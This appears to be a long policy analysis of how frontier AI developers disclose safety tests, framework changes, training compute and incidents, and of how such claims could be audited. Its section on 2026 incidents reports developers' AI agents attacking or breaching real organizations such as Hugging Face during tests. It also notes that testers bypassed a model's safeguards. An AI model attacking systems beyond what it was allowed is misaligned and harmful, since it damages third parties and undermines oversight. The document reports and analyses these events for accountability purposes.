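The *AI Index Report* contains a table of published test results for frontier models. According to the trade publication AI News, developers consistently reported results for capability tests, but most of the entries for safety, fairness and security tests were empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of those tests.

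Expense and the risk of helping rivals explain missing safety scores less well than they explain missing compute figures. A developer that has just published a dozen capability scores could add a safety score at little extra expense, and rivals would learn almost nothing from it. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help companies sell their models, whereas reports of risks could increase their liability and invite lawsuits. Good safety results also bring in few customers, so the unraveling argument probably fails in its assumption that a developer gains by looking better.

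An empty entry could also mean that the developer never ran that test, as in Dye's model of missing evidence. According to AI News's account of the survey, developers do test safety internally but rarely report the results in a common form.

The capability scores are hard to verify. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released what outsiders would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score is due to that overlap.

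### Late and missing system cards

Under the Biden administration, leading developers promised the White House to publish a report for every significant new model they released. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two cases from 2025 that put this promise in doubt. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

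Google said that the first release was experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own card. Both explanations rely on loose wording in the promise. Transformer reports that some people argue it doesn't require companies to publish a report at the same time as the model, and it leaves developers to judge which models are significant.

For those weeks, outsiders did not know whether Google had done any safety testing. This is again Dye's case, but only until the report settled the question. A short delay could come from slow paperwork, an unwelcome result that someone wanted to fix, or a wish to launch before a competitor. Readers could have told these reasons apart if Google had stated on the day of release which tests it had finished.

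The White House promises also covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had signed, 11 of which had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies made new disclosures because of the index. Asking a specific question in public seems to have had some effect, as Grossman's argument about buyers who know what to ask would suggest. The question was also an easy one, since even Anthropic and Google, which cited security as a reason to withhold other information, answered it.

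### Grading the safety frameworks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The grades cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

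A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. At least one developer has made each of the commitments behind that figure, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why the median is 18 percent. The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Combining the best governance practices would give a score of 75 percent, while the median is 20 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, although auditing is a long-established practice.

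Even the best framework did badly on some criteria. No developer scored as much as 25 percent for saying how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero for looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Developers may not know how to do these things well, in which case they have nothing to disclose.

Many of the commitments are vague. Developers write that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". The unraveling argument requires statements that readers can check, and almost any conduct would be consistent with these. A fully skeptical reader would treat such a commitment as no commitment. But the argument doesn't directly apply to promises, which make up most of a framework. A developer that fully intends to pause might still avoid a firm promise because it can't foresee the circumstances, and Stelling and colleagues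 allow that some of this discretion may be pragmatic.

### Changes that nobody announced

Developers also revise their frameworks, and a reader who knows only the old version may not notice. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Zhu then checked whether a reader would have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision alone, such as an announcement or a list of changes.

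Developers had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced. Those eight revisions contained 392 changes to the developers' commitments. Developers left 30 percent of these changes out of their accounts. For another 34 percent, they named the commitment or kind of commitment affected but didn't say what had happened to it. By a strict standard that counts both groups, 64 percent of the changes were silent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

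In one version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind set a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the next version, which referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them somewhere else. Where developers had published an account, 70 percent of these changes were silent by the strict standard, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The silent share was higher for the first group in seven of the eight revisions.

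The numbers only partly support reading this as concealment. If the accounts had omitted weakened commitments at the same rate as strengthened ones, they would have mentioned about 33 of the 252 changes they left out. Most of the omissions seem to occur because the accounts are too general to mention individual commitments, whether weakened or strengthened. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may just be keen on the new measures they have added.

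Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models did the first round of coding and the checks on it, a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic's framework is one of those in the study. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, but rarely on whether it had mentioned the change at all. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

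The unraveling argument assumes that readers notice what is missing, and that premise fails here. If customers and officials routinely compared the old and new versions of a framework themselves, a developer would gain nothing by leaving a change out of its announcement. Effort and a lack of evidence can't explain much of the omission, since both versions are usually public and a marked-up copy takes minutes to produce. Anthropic published a marked-up copy for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, and its written account of that revision omitted 58 of 86 changes by the strict standard.

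### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States report important events to the securities regulator on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, and may also use the form for other news. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small AI model, to classify the 7,440 filings that had enough text. It rated 66.6 percent positive, 18.4 percent negative and the rest neutral. They also found that safety rarely came up in the filings.

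They treat this as evidence of a gap in disclosure. Companies may well be holding back bad news, and investors could seldom tell, because they don't know which companies have had an AI failure to report. But the same figures would appear if companies had more good news than bad. Many of the filings announce commercial agreements, which are good news almost by definition. Measuring what companies withheld would require an independent list of AI failures to compare with the filings, or at least the share of filings on other subjects that are positive.

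The study also provides little evidence about frontier developers. Smaller companies made most of the filings, while Amazon made 14 in almost three years and Microsoft made 10. OpenAI and Anthropic made none because, as private companies, they did not have to file.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that their models had attacked or broken into real systems. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the three breaches mentioned earlier, and Meta followed on 5 August. Google had an incident in May but confirmed it only after a press report in September.

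Three disclosures in 17 days look like unraveling, but fear of being found out could produce the same sequence. Before July, few customers would have suspected that a developer was hiding such an incident, so a developer lost nothing by staying silent. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, customers had reason to wonder whether any other developer that ran similar tests was hiding one too. But a developer that expects a victim or a journalist to expose an incident does better to announce it first, whatever its rivals have done.

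Rivals' disclosures tend to bring out mild incidents, but it takes the threat of exposure to bring out the worst ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that admitting a mild incident costs a developer $20 million in lost business and admitting a severe one costs $80 million. At first customers suspect nothing, so silence costs nothing. After two rivals admit incidents, suspicion costs every silent developer $30 million. A developer with a mild incident now saves $10 million by disclosing it. One with a severe incident still does better to keep quiet, unless it fears exposure. If exposure would bring its total loss to $120 million, it should disclose once it puts the chance of exposure above about 56 percent.

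The risk of discovery better explains OpenAI's disclosure. No rival had disclosed first, and the victim, Hugging Face, already knew that something had happened. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. Staying silent would have been risky because Hugging Face had its own logs and a strong reason to trace the attack.

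Anthropic's disclosure is harder to interpret. The tests dated back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic announced the breaches ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that OpenAI's disclosure influenced it. OpenAI's news might have made silence look worse, or made the affected organizations more likely to check their own records. It might also have prompted Anthropic to search old test logs and find breaches it hadn't known about, in which case it had nothing to withhold before July. The same possibilities apply to Meta, and legal duties to report some incidents could have influenced all of these companies.

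Google's case is the best evidence that rivals' disclosures do not put strong pressure on a developer to disclose. By 5 August three competitors had admitted incidents, so suspicion of the remaining large developers should have been highest then. Google still did not confirm its own incident until press reports prompted it to. It may have thought the incident too minor to announce, or expected customers not to ask.

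The four cases probably make disclosure look more common than it is, because the list can't include incidents that a developer kept secret and nobody else discovered. To distinguish between the explanations, an investigator would need to know when each company learned of its incident, when it decided to publish, and whether a victim or reporter contacted it in between.

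## Checking claims about training compute

Most frontier developers keep their training compute secret, and if they published it, readers would still need a way to check the figure. Compute should be one of the easier facts to check, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves behind bills, electricity records and computer logs. A developer can also estimate a run's compute in two ways, from the model and from the machines, and a checker can compare the results.

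### Two estimates of one run

One method counts operations. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does about one multiplication and one addition with each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Working out how to adjust them takes about twice as many operations again, so the total is six per parameter per token. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, training compute *C* is therefore

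*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach (their utilization) and the training time in seconds. Suppose the developer trained this model on 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilization for 60 days:

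*C* ≈ 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second estimate is about 15 percent higher. The utilization figure is the first thing to question, since an average of 34.7 percent would make the two estimates agree. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend that outsiders who don't know the true figure assume 30 percent. That would give 3.1 × 10²⁵ here, lower than the first estimate.

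The simple formula also ignores the operations that relate each token to the others around it, which increase with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. An omission of that size would explain nearly half of the gap in the example. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which the formula doesn't count. If they recalculated all of them, the chips would do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The 60 days may also include fine-tuning that the 15 trillion tokens do not.

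Mistakes about the model or the chips can matter much more. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. If the model in the example used 100 billion parameters per token, the first estimate would fall to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Chips also run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so using the wrong peak speed can double or halve the second estimate.

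In guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method if the developer documents its assumptions and believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The two estimates in the example agree within that margin, and both are far above the threshold, so the difference between them has no legal effect. But a developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be over the threshold without breaking the accuracy rule.

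Developers and regulators may prefer different methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, considers counting operations more precise and often preferable in its *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware estimate. Developers treat model size and the amount of training data as trade secrets, but are less protective of hardware figures, some of which a cloud company could confirm. The hardware estimate therefore reveals less commercially sensitive information. However, it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, so a rule that counts only some training techniques requires counting operations.

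### What to include in the total

Both estimates depend on which operations a rule counts toward the model's training compute. Everyone counts the main training run, and the Commission's general rule is to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces what worked. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used both to generate the attempts and to learn from them, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and would be of little use to another model.

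Erben and colleagues disagree with the European Commission about synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has produced. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for any data that other models could reuse, partly because a developer that bought the same data would not know how much compute had gone into it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the compute budget for the main training stage of phi-4, a model that used an unusually large amount of it.

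Distillation is harder to deal with. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and the Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Epoch AI points to DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. A developer could train a teacher with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a student with 8 × 10²⁴, and the student would fall below the European threshold despite having much of the teacher's ability. But if the rule counted the teacher's compute in full, any student of that teacher would exceed the threshold, even one designed for a phone.

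The Frontier Model Forum opposes counting versions that the developer discards, because nothing from them goes directly into the final model. The Commission similarly excludes failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something. One argument for counting them is that a developer may need several failures to find the settings that work. Under the Forum's rule, a developer that trained three versions at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and released one would report only a third of the compute it used. Counting all three would better reflect the developer's effort, but it would overstate the compute behind the released model and could discourage useful experiments. The Forum's rule seems reasonable for a threshold meant to track what a model can do, although the Forum's members would also benefit from having less to report.

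The Forum and the Commission also both leave out recalculated results. The Forum would allow approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, and would have developers report only the best of several variants of a model in a fixed period, such as six months.

Two honest developers could report different totals for identical work if they count compute differently, so a checker can't call a figure false until the checker and the developer have agreed on what it should include. CSET notes that companies lack consistent records of compute, in some cases even between their own divisions, which makes compute hard to audit.

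### Bills, power meters and cloud logs

The least intrusive check uses records that already exist. The run in the example took 28.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the developer would have invoices for about $58 million, and at an assumed 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the data center would have used 28.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A regulator could compare both figures with the developer's two estimates. If the bills were much larger, the developer would need to explain them, but the explanation could be innocent, since invoices don't show how the developer used the chips.

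Erben and colleagues consider such comparisons highly feasible under the AI Act's existing powers to request information. But because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, they treat a mismatch as evidence of a violation only if it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. A developer that reported half its true compute might therefore go undetected unless the regulator also asked for the figures behind each estimate. A developer that falsified all its records consistently could understate its compute by more without being caught.

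Power readings can support a closer estimate. *FLOP around and find out*, an online account of a small experiment, tried to infer the number of operations in a training job without seeing the code. It used 88 simulated training jobs on two Nvidia V100s, an old chip model. It calibrated the method on two-thirds of the jobs, for which the true count was known, and tested it on the rest. A simple formula based on power alone had a median error of 12.9 percent. Adding data on memory use and traffic between the chips made the formula slightly less accurate, but a small neural network that used these data along with power reduced the error to 10.4 percent. The error was larger for jobs designed to mislead the method. Nobody knows yet whether the method would work as well in a data center running many kinds of work at once on 20,000 modern chips.

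Cloud companies can check a developer's claims about training compute against their own records. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill customers and monitor performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator first look for the pattern of a large training run, such as tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks. It could then multiply the chips' combined speed by the time and an assumed utilization. The result is an upper limit on the size of the run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

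The technology for this check was largely in place in 2025, but the necessary laws were not. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so a European regulator would depend on other governments or on the companies' goodwill. The check also gives weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records as proof. This would probably be cheap, and readers would have reason to suspect a developer that rented its chips but never produced the records.

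### Counting chips

A regulator can also keep an inventory of large computing clusters and their owners, using company announcements, compulsory reports and chipmakers' sales records. Satellite images could reveal an unreported cluster, but Erben and colleagues would use them only as a last resort. Counting is easier because chip production is concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

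An inventory shows what a company could have trained. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equal to 100,000 of the chips in the example. A cluster of 20,000 would have fallen below that level, yet at 40 percent utilization it could pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The reporting level made more sense for the runs the order was meant to cover, which were ten times as large.

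### Rerunning parts of the training

None of these records shows that a particular model came out of a particular run. To show this, a developer can save a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Yonadav Shavit proposed a monitoring system based on this idea in 2023, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on tools for checking transcripts the same year. The checker picks a random stretch of training between two checkpoints, reruns it from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips do not all round numbers in the same way.

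Random checks can take much less computation than repeating the whole run. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 stretches and 5 percent of them are false. If the checker reruns 60 at random, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch. Those 60 reruns take 0.6 percent of the training computation, or about a week's work for 1,000 of the chips in the example. But if only ten stretches were false, the same number of reruns would have about a 6 percent chance of finding one. The checker should therefore also rerun any stretch in which the model changed unusually fast.

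A transcript that passes is strong evidence that the declared data and steps produced the model, and the number of operations follows from them. But the checker needs access to the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, so the check would probably have to happen in the developer's own data center or in a neutral one that both sides controlled.

Partial reruns need no new kind of chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of a scheme that relies partly on them as medium and puts the time needed at less than a year. Shavit's full system is much more ambitious. As Erben and colleagues describe it, chips would log their own activity and be tracked from factory to data center, and regulators would regularly inspect the logs. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for this did not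 exist yet.

### Cryptographic proofs and chips that sign their work

A developer could use a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince a checker that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the private data that went into it. For a training run, the developer would first issue a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and the model without revealing them. It would then prove that the declared training procedure produces that model from that data. Because the procedure fixes the number of steps, the proof would establish how much compute the run required.

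This is far from practical for large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as substantially harder to prove than the use of a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early methods worked mainly for very simple models, and that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. If the language model in the example processed 16 million tokens per step, its training would take about 940,000 steps. Proving them one after another at 15 minutes each would take nearly 27 years, and each step would take far longer than 15 minutes because the model is much larger than VGG-11.

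Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving how a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But a developer that had used ten times its declared compute could produce the same proof, because the method does not examine the training.

With *hardware attestation*, a chip or a device attached to it signs a record of the chip's work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes several versions. Engineers could fit tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing machines, but these could not record what the chips were calculating. The newest chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. It can already support some checks, but it probably could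 not withstand every government that might try to break it. Future chips could in principle attest to any property of a calculation.

Experts disagree about when such chips might be ready for use between rival states. The most optimistic estimate the board reports is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it can't be done. A regulator that can enter a company's data center and fine the company for tampering may be able to use weaker hardware than rival states would need.

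### Runs that nobody declared

A transcript, a proof or a signed record can show that a declared training run was as described, but a developer could prove one run and not disclose another. The developer can't directly prove that there were no other runs, but it can account for nearly everything its chips did and show that the remaining chip time was too little for another large run.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips and a checker examines a period of 90 days, or 4.5 million chip-days. The declared run used 1.2 million of these, and the checker confirms that the developer spent another 2.7 million on serving customers and other work. The remaining 600,000 chip-days would be enough for a run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the European threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would have to account for about 94 percent of its chip time. A method with an error of 10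 percent, such as the power readings described earlier, would not be accurate enough unless its errors on different jobs canceled out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes this kind of comparison between verified use and total capacity. It also notes that recalculated results complicate the comparison. A developer that recalculates results might truthfully declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips had done 1.5 × 10²⁵. Discarded versions create a similar gap, because the rules leave them out of a model's total even though they used chip time. A developer would therefore need separate accounts of each model's training compute and of everything its chips did.

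Signed records would make the second set easier to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests attaching the number of chip-hours to each certificate. If the checker knows how many chips there are and the developer says they ran almost continuously, the developer can account for all the hours only by handing over every certificate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining receipts to show that a developer has not trained any model above a given size.

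In Dye's model, a developer can hide bad evidence because readers don't know whether it exists. With a full account of chip time, a developer can't hide evidence about large training runs this way, because a missing certificate leaves a gap in the hours. Readers could then treat the gap as bad news, although they couldn't tell from it what the chips had been doing.

All of these checks depend on a complete count of the developer's chips. If the developer has another 10,000 that the checker doesn't know about, its accounts can balance and still be incomplete. A regulator would need sales records from chipmakers and information from cloud companies about their largest customers, similar to what banks collect about theirs to prevent money laundering. Many of those chipmakers and cloud companies are outside any one regulator's jurisdiction.

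Employees and released models can also provide evidence of a secret training run, and neither source requires a count. Employees may know about the run, so legal protection for whistleblowers makes it harder to hide. Performance improves fairly predictably with compute, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate compute from a released model's test results, as Epoch AI does for secretive developers. A surprisingly good result would justify an investigation, but the developer might have found a better training method or trained the model on a strong model's outputs. A model kept for internal use would not appear in public tests.

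### How well compute tracks risk

Even a perfectly verified compute figure is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't show how well the developer has tested or safeguarded the model.

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI reports that when legislators drafted the AI Act, the main training stage accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Later stages can now improve a model far more per operation. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used in GPT-4o's main training. That comparison is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools such as web search, or more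 time to work on each answer, without adding to its training compute.

These problems are serious if a rule treats compute as a measure of danger, but less so if it uses compute to decide which models to examine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as Erben and colleagues' study, recommends the second use. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, unlike test results, and regulators can compare it across companies. Some dangerous models, particularly distilled ones, will still fall below any threshold, so a regulator also needs the power to examine a model because of what it can do.

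Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising it as training runs grow. Their projections of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the upper end of that range, passing the threshold would be very weak evidence that a model was at the frontier.

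## Checking safety tests

Because compute is only a rough guide to danger, readers also depend on the developer's claim that it tested the model and found it safe enough. The developer could prove some parts of that claim almost completely, but other parts depend on judgment, however much evidence it provides.

### The parts of a safety claim

The model the developer tested has to be the model people use. Developers keep many versions of each model, and a version's risks also depend on the filters, instructions and tools around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer can change these without changing the model. An accurate audit of one version could then be misleading about the version on sale. The table lists this requirement and the other parts of the claim.

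| Part of the claim | What could prove it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | A comparison of the two models' files and settings | Whether the developer changes them later |
| The developer ran the tests it lists | Logs, an outside witness or a signed record | Very little |
| It reported the results correctly | Someone else's rerun of a sample of the tests | How to grade debatable answers |
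| It left out nothing adverse | A complete log of tests and an account of all chip time | Small, informal trials |
| The tests would have found the danger | Harder tests by independent experts | Whether a better tester would have found it |

Repeating a test can confirm the developer's report without showing that the model is safe. If a model failed to write a cyberattack because the testers gave it poor tools, it will probably fail again when an auditor repeats the test with the same tools. Unreported tests are also harder to rule out than hidden training runs, because many safety tests need very little compute. Whether a model is safe enough also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which test results can't determine.

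### Reporting standards

Before anyone can check a test, the developer has to describe it properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 questions, some of which are alternatives, cover the exact version tested, the methods testers used to bring out the model's abilities, the number of runs, and how well human experts do on the same test questions.

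To interpret a safety test result, a reader needs to know which safeguards were active during the test and how the developer built the test. A model that refuses to answer will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge, but that score is a poor measure of what a criminal could get from the model after finding a way past the safeguards. For its o3 model, OpenAI made a published test of laboratory skills harder by replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. A reader who missed that change would have drawn the wrong conclusion from comparing o3's score with published scores.

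STREAM also covers how developers interpret test results. A developer should say which results would have changed its conclusion, whether it committed to them in advance, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer gives it to a third party, such as a government institute, instead of publishing it, and includes the third party's statement in the public report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers only reporting, so a weak test could earn full marks if the developer described it fully.

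Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards to be filled in by software from existing sources, because evaluators had seldom adopted earlier forms that they had to fill in by hand. A partly completed card still counts, and it shows how much is missing. For the median test, the sources supplied 10.7 percent of the documentation in the framework. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and test, the outsiders gave 16.6 percent of the settings needed to repeat it and the developers gave none. These figures cover AI tests of every kind and depend on what the databases had captured, so system cards may describe safety tests more fully than the figures suggest.

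### Audits at four levels

A developer could invent its answers to every question in a reporting standard. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose audits in which outsiders see confidential evidence, and define four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far readers can rely on the result.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing from outside, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the developer hides |
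| 2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the developer's own tests, and the developer followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, secret models and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to all models, training data and safety discussions | The developer carried out no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, and collusion |
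| 4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the developer. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can detect a developer that reported only its favorable results. The auditor also compares statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models to confirm that they match. That would cover much of the first three rows of the earlier table, if the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. An auditor needs level 3 to say much about omissions. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States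 and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors had already done some level 1 assessments. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and the two highest levels sometime in 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models, so they may be inclined to favor more auditing.

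They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. The training run in the earlier compute example used about $58 million of chip time, so a $1 million audit would add less than 2 percent to that cost. Certification cost alone is therefore unlikely to deter a frontier developer from getting an audit, although it could deter a small one.

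An audit can also make non-disclosure more informative. An auditor who requests a file they know exists can learn more from a refusal than a customer can from a gap in a system card. Under existing standards for financial audits, an auditor who can't get the necessary evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate reason, with a fair process for settling disputes.

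### Tests by government institutes

Governments can test models themselves. In November 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint test of a model before its release. The model was an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, it completed 36 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and testers bypassed its safeguards and got answers it should have refused to give. Publishing such findings is some evidence of independence, but the US institute tested the model under a voluntary agreement.

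A developer can refuse to let an institute test its model. Anthropic did not let the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The reason may have been innocent, such as a dispute over security or timing. But readers could take the refusal into account only because unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* about it. An institute could make such refusals public by publishing a list of the models it had asked to test and the developers' replies.

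In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared how nine high-risk industries organize audits, to see when governments do the work themselves. In aviation, public bodies design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors check the products and public bodies supervise the auditors. Governments tended to do more where the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and the risks were uncertain or fell on third parties. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the model tests that need the deepest access, and leave most other audits to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their comparison, as they acknowledge, shows what governments do, not what works best.

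### Tests that hardware can certify

An *attested evaluation* uses the confidential computing described earlier to certify that a particular test ran on a particular model. The developer loads the model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of the chip, and the evaluator loads the test questions. The chip releases only the score and signs a record that includes short codes calculated from the model, the questions and the testing software. Even a small change to the model would change its code.

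The developer can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them, and the evaluator never gets a copy of the model. If the chips that serve customers sign the same code, readers also know that the tested model is the one in use. So the developer could prove the first three parts of its claim without revealing the model. The filters and instructions around the model would need their own codes too, or the developer could change them without anyone noticing.

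Even with attested evaluations, a developer could run ten tests and show readers only the best result, unless the evaluator numbered the runs and published the total. An easy test would also produce a valid record. Attestation works better for fixed sets of questions than for red-teaming, in which testers change their approach as they learn how a model behaves.

Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such evaluations on Nvidia H100 chips, with software from the privacy organization OpenMined. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small systems not in commercial use.

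### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. The aim was to let evaluators find problems that a company hadn't told them about.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what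 it covers.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, may publish without approval, subject to similar redactions. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on those terms. If its review never appeared, readers wouldn't know whether it was unfavorable or just unfinished.

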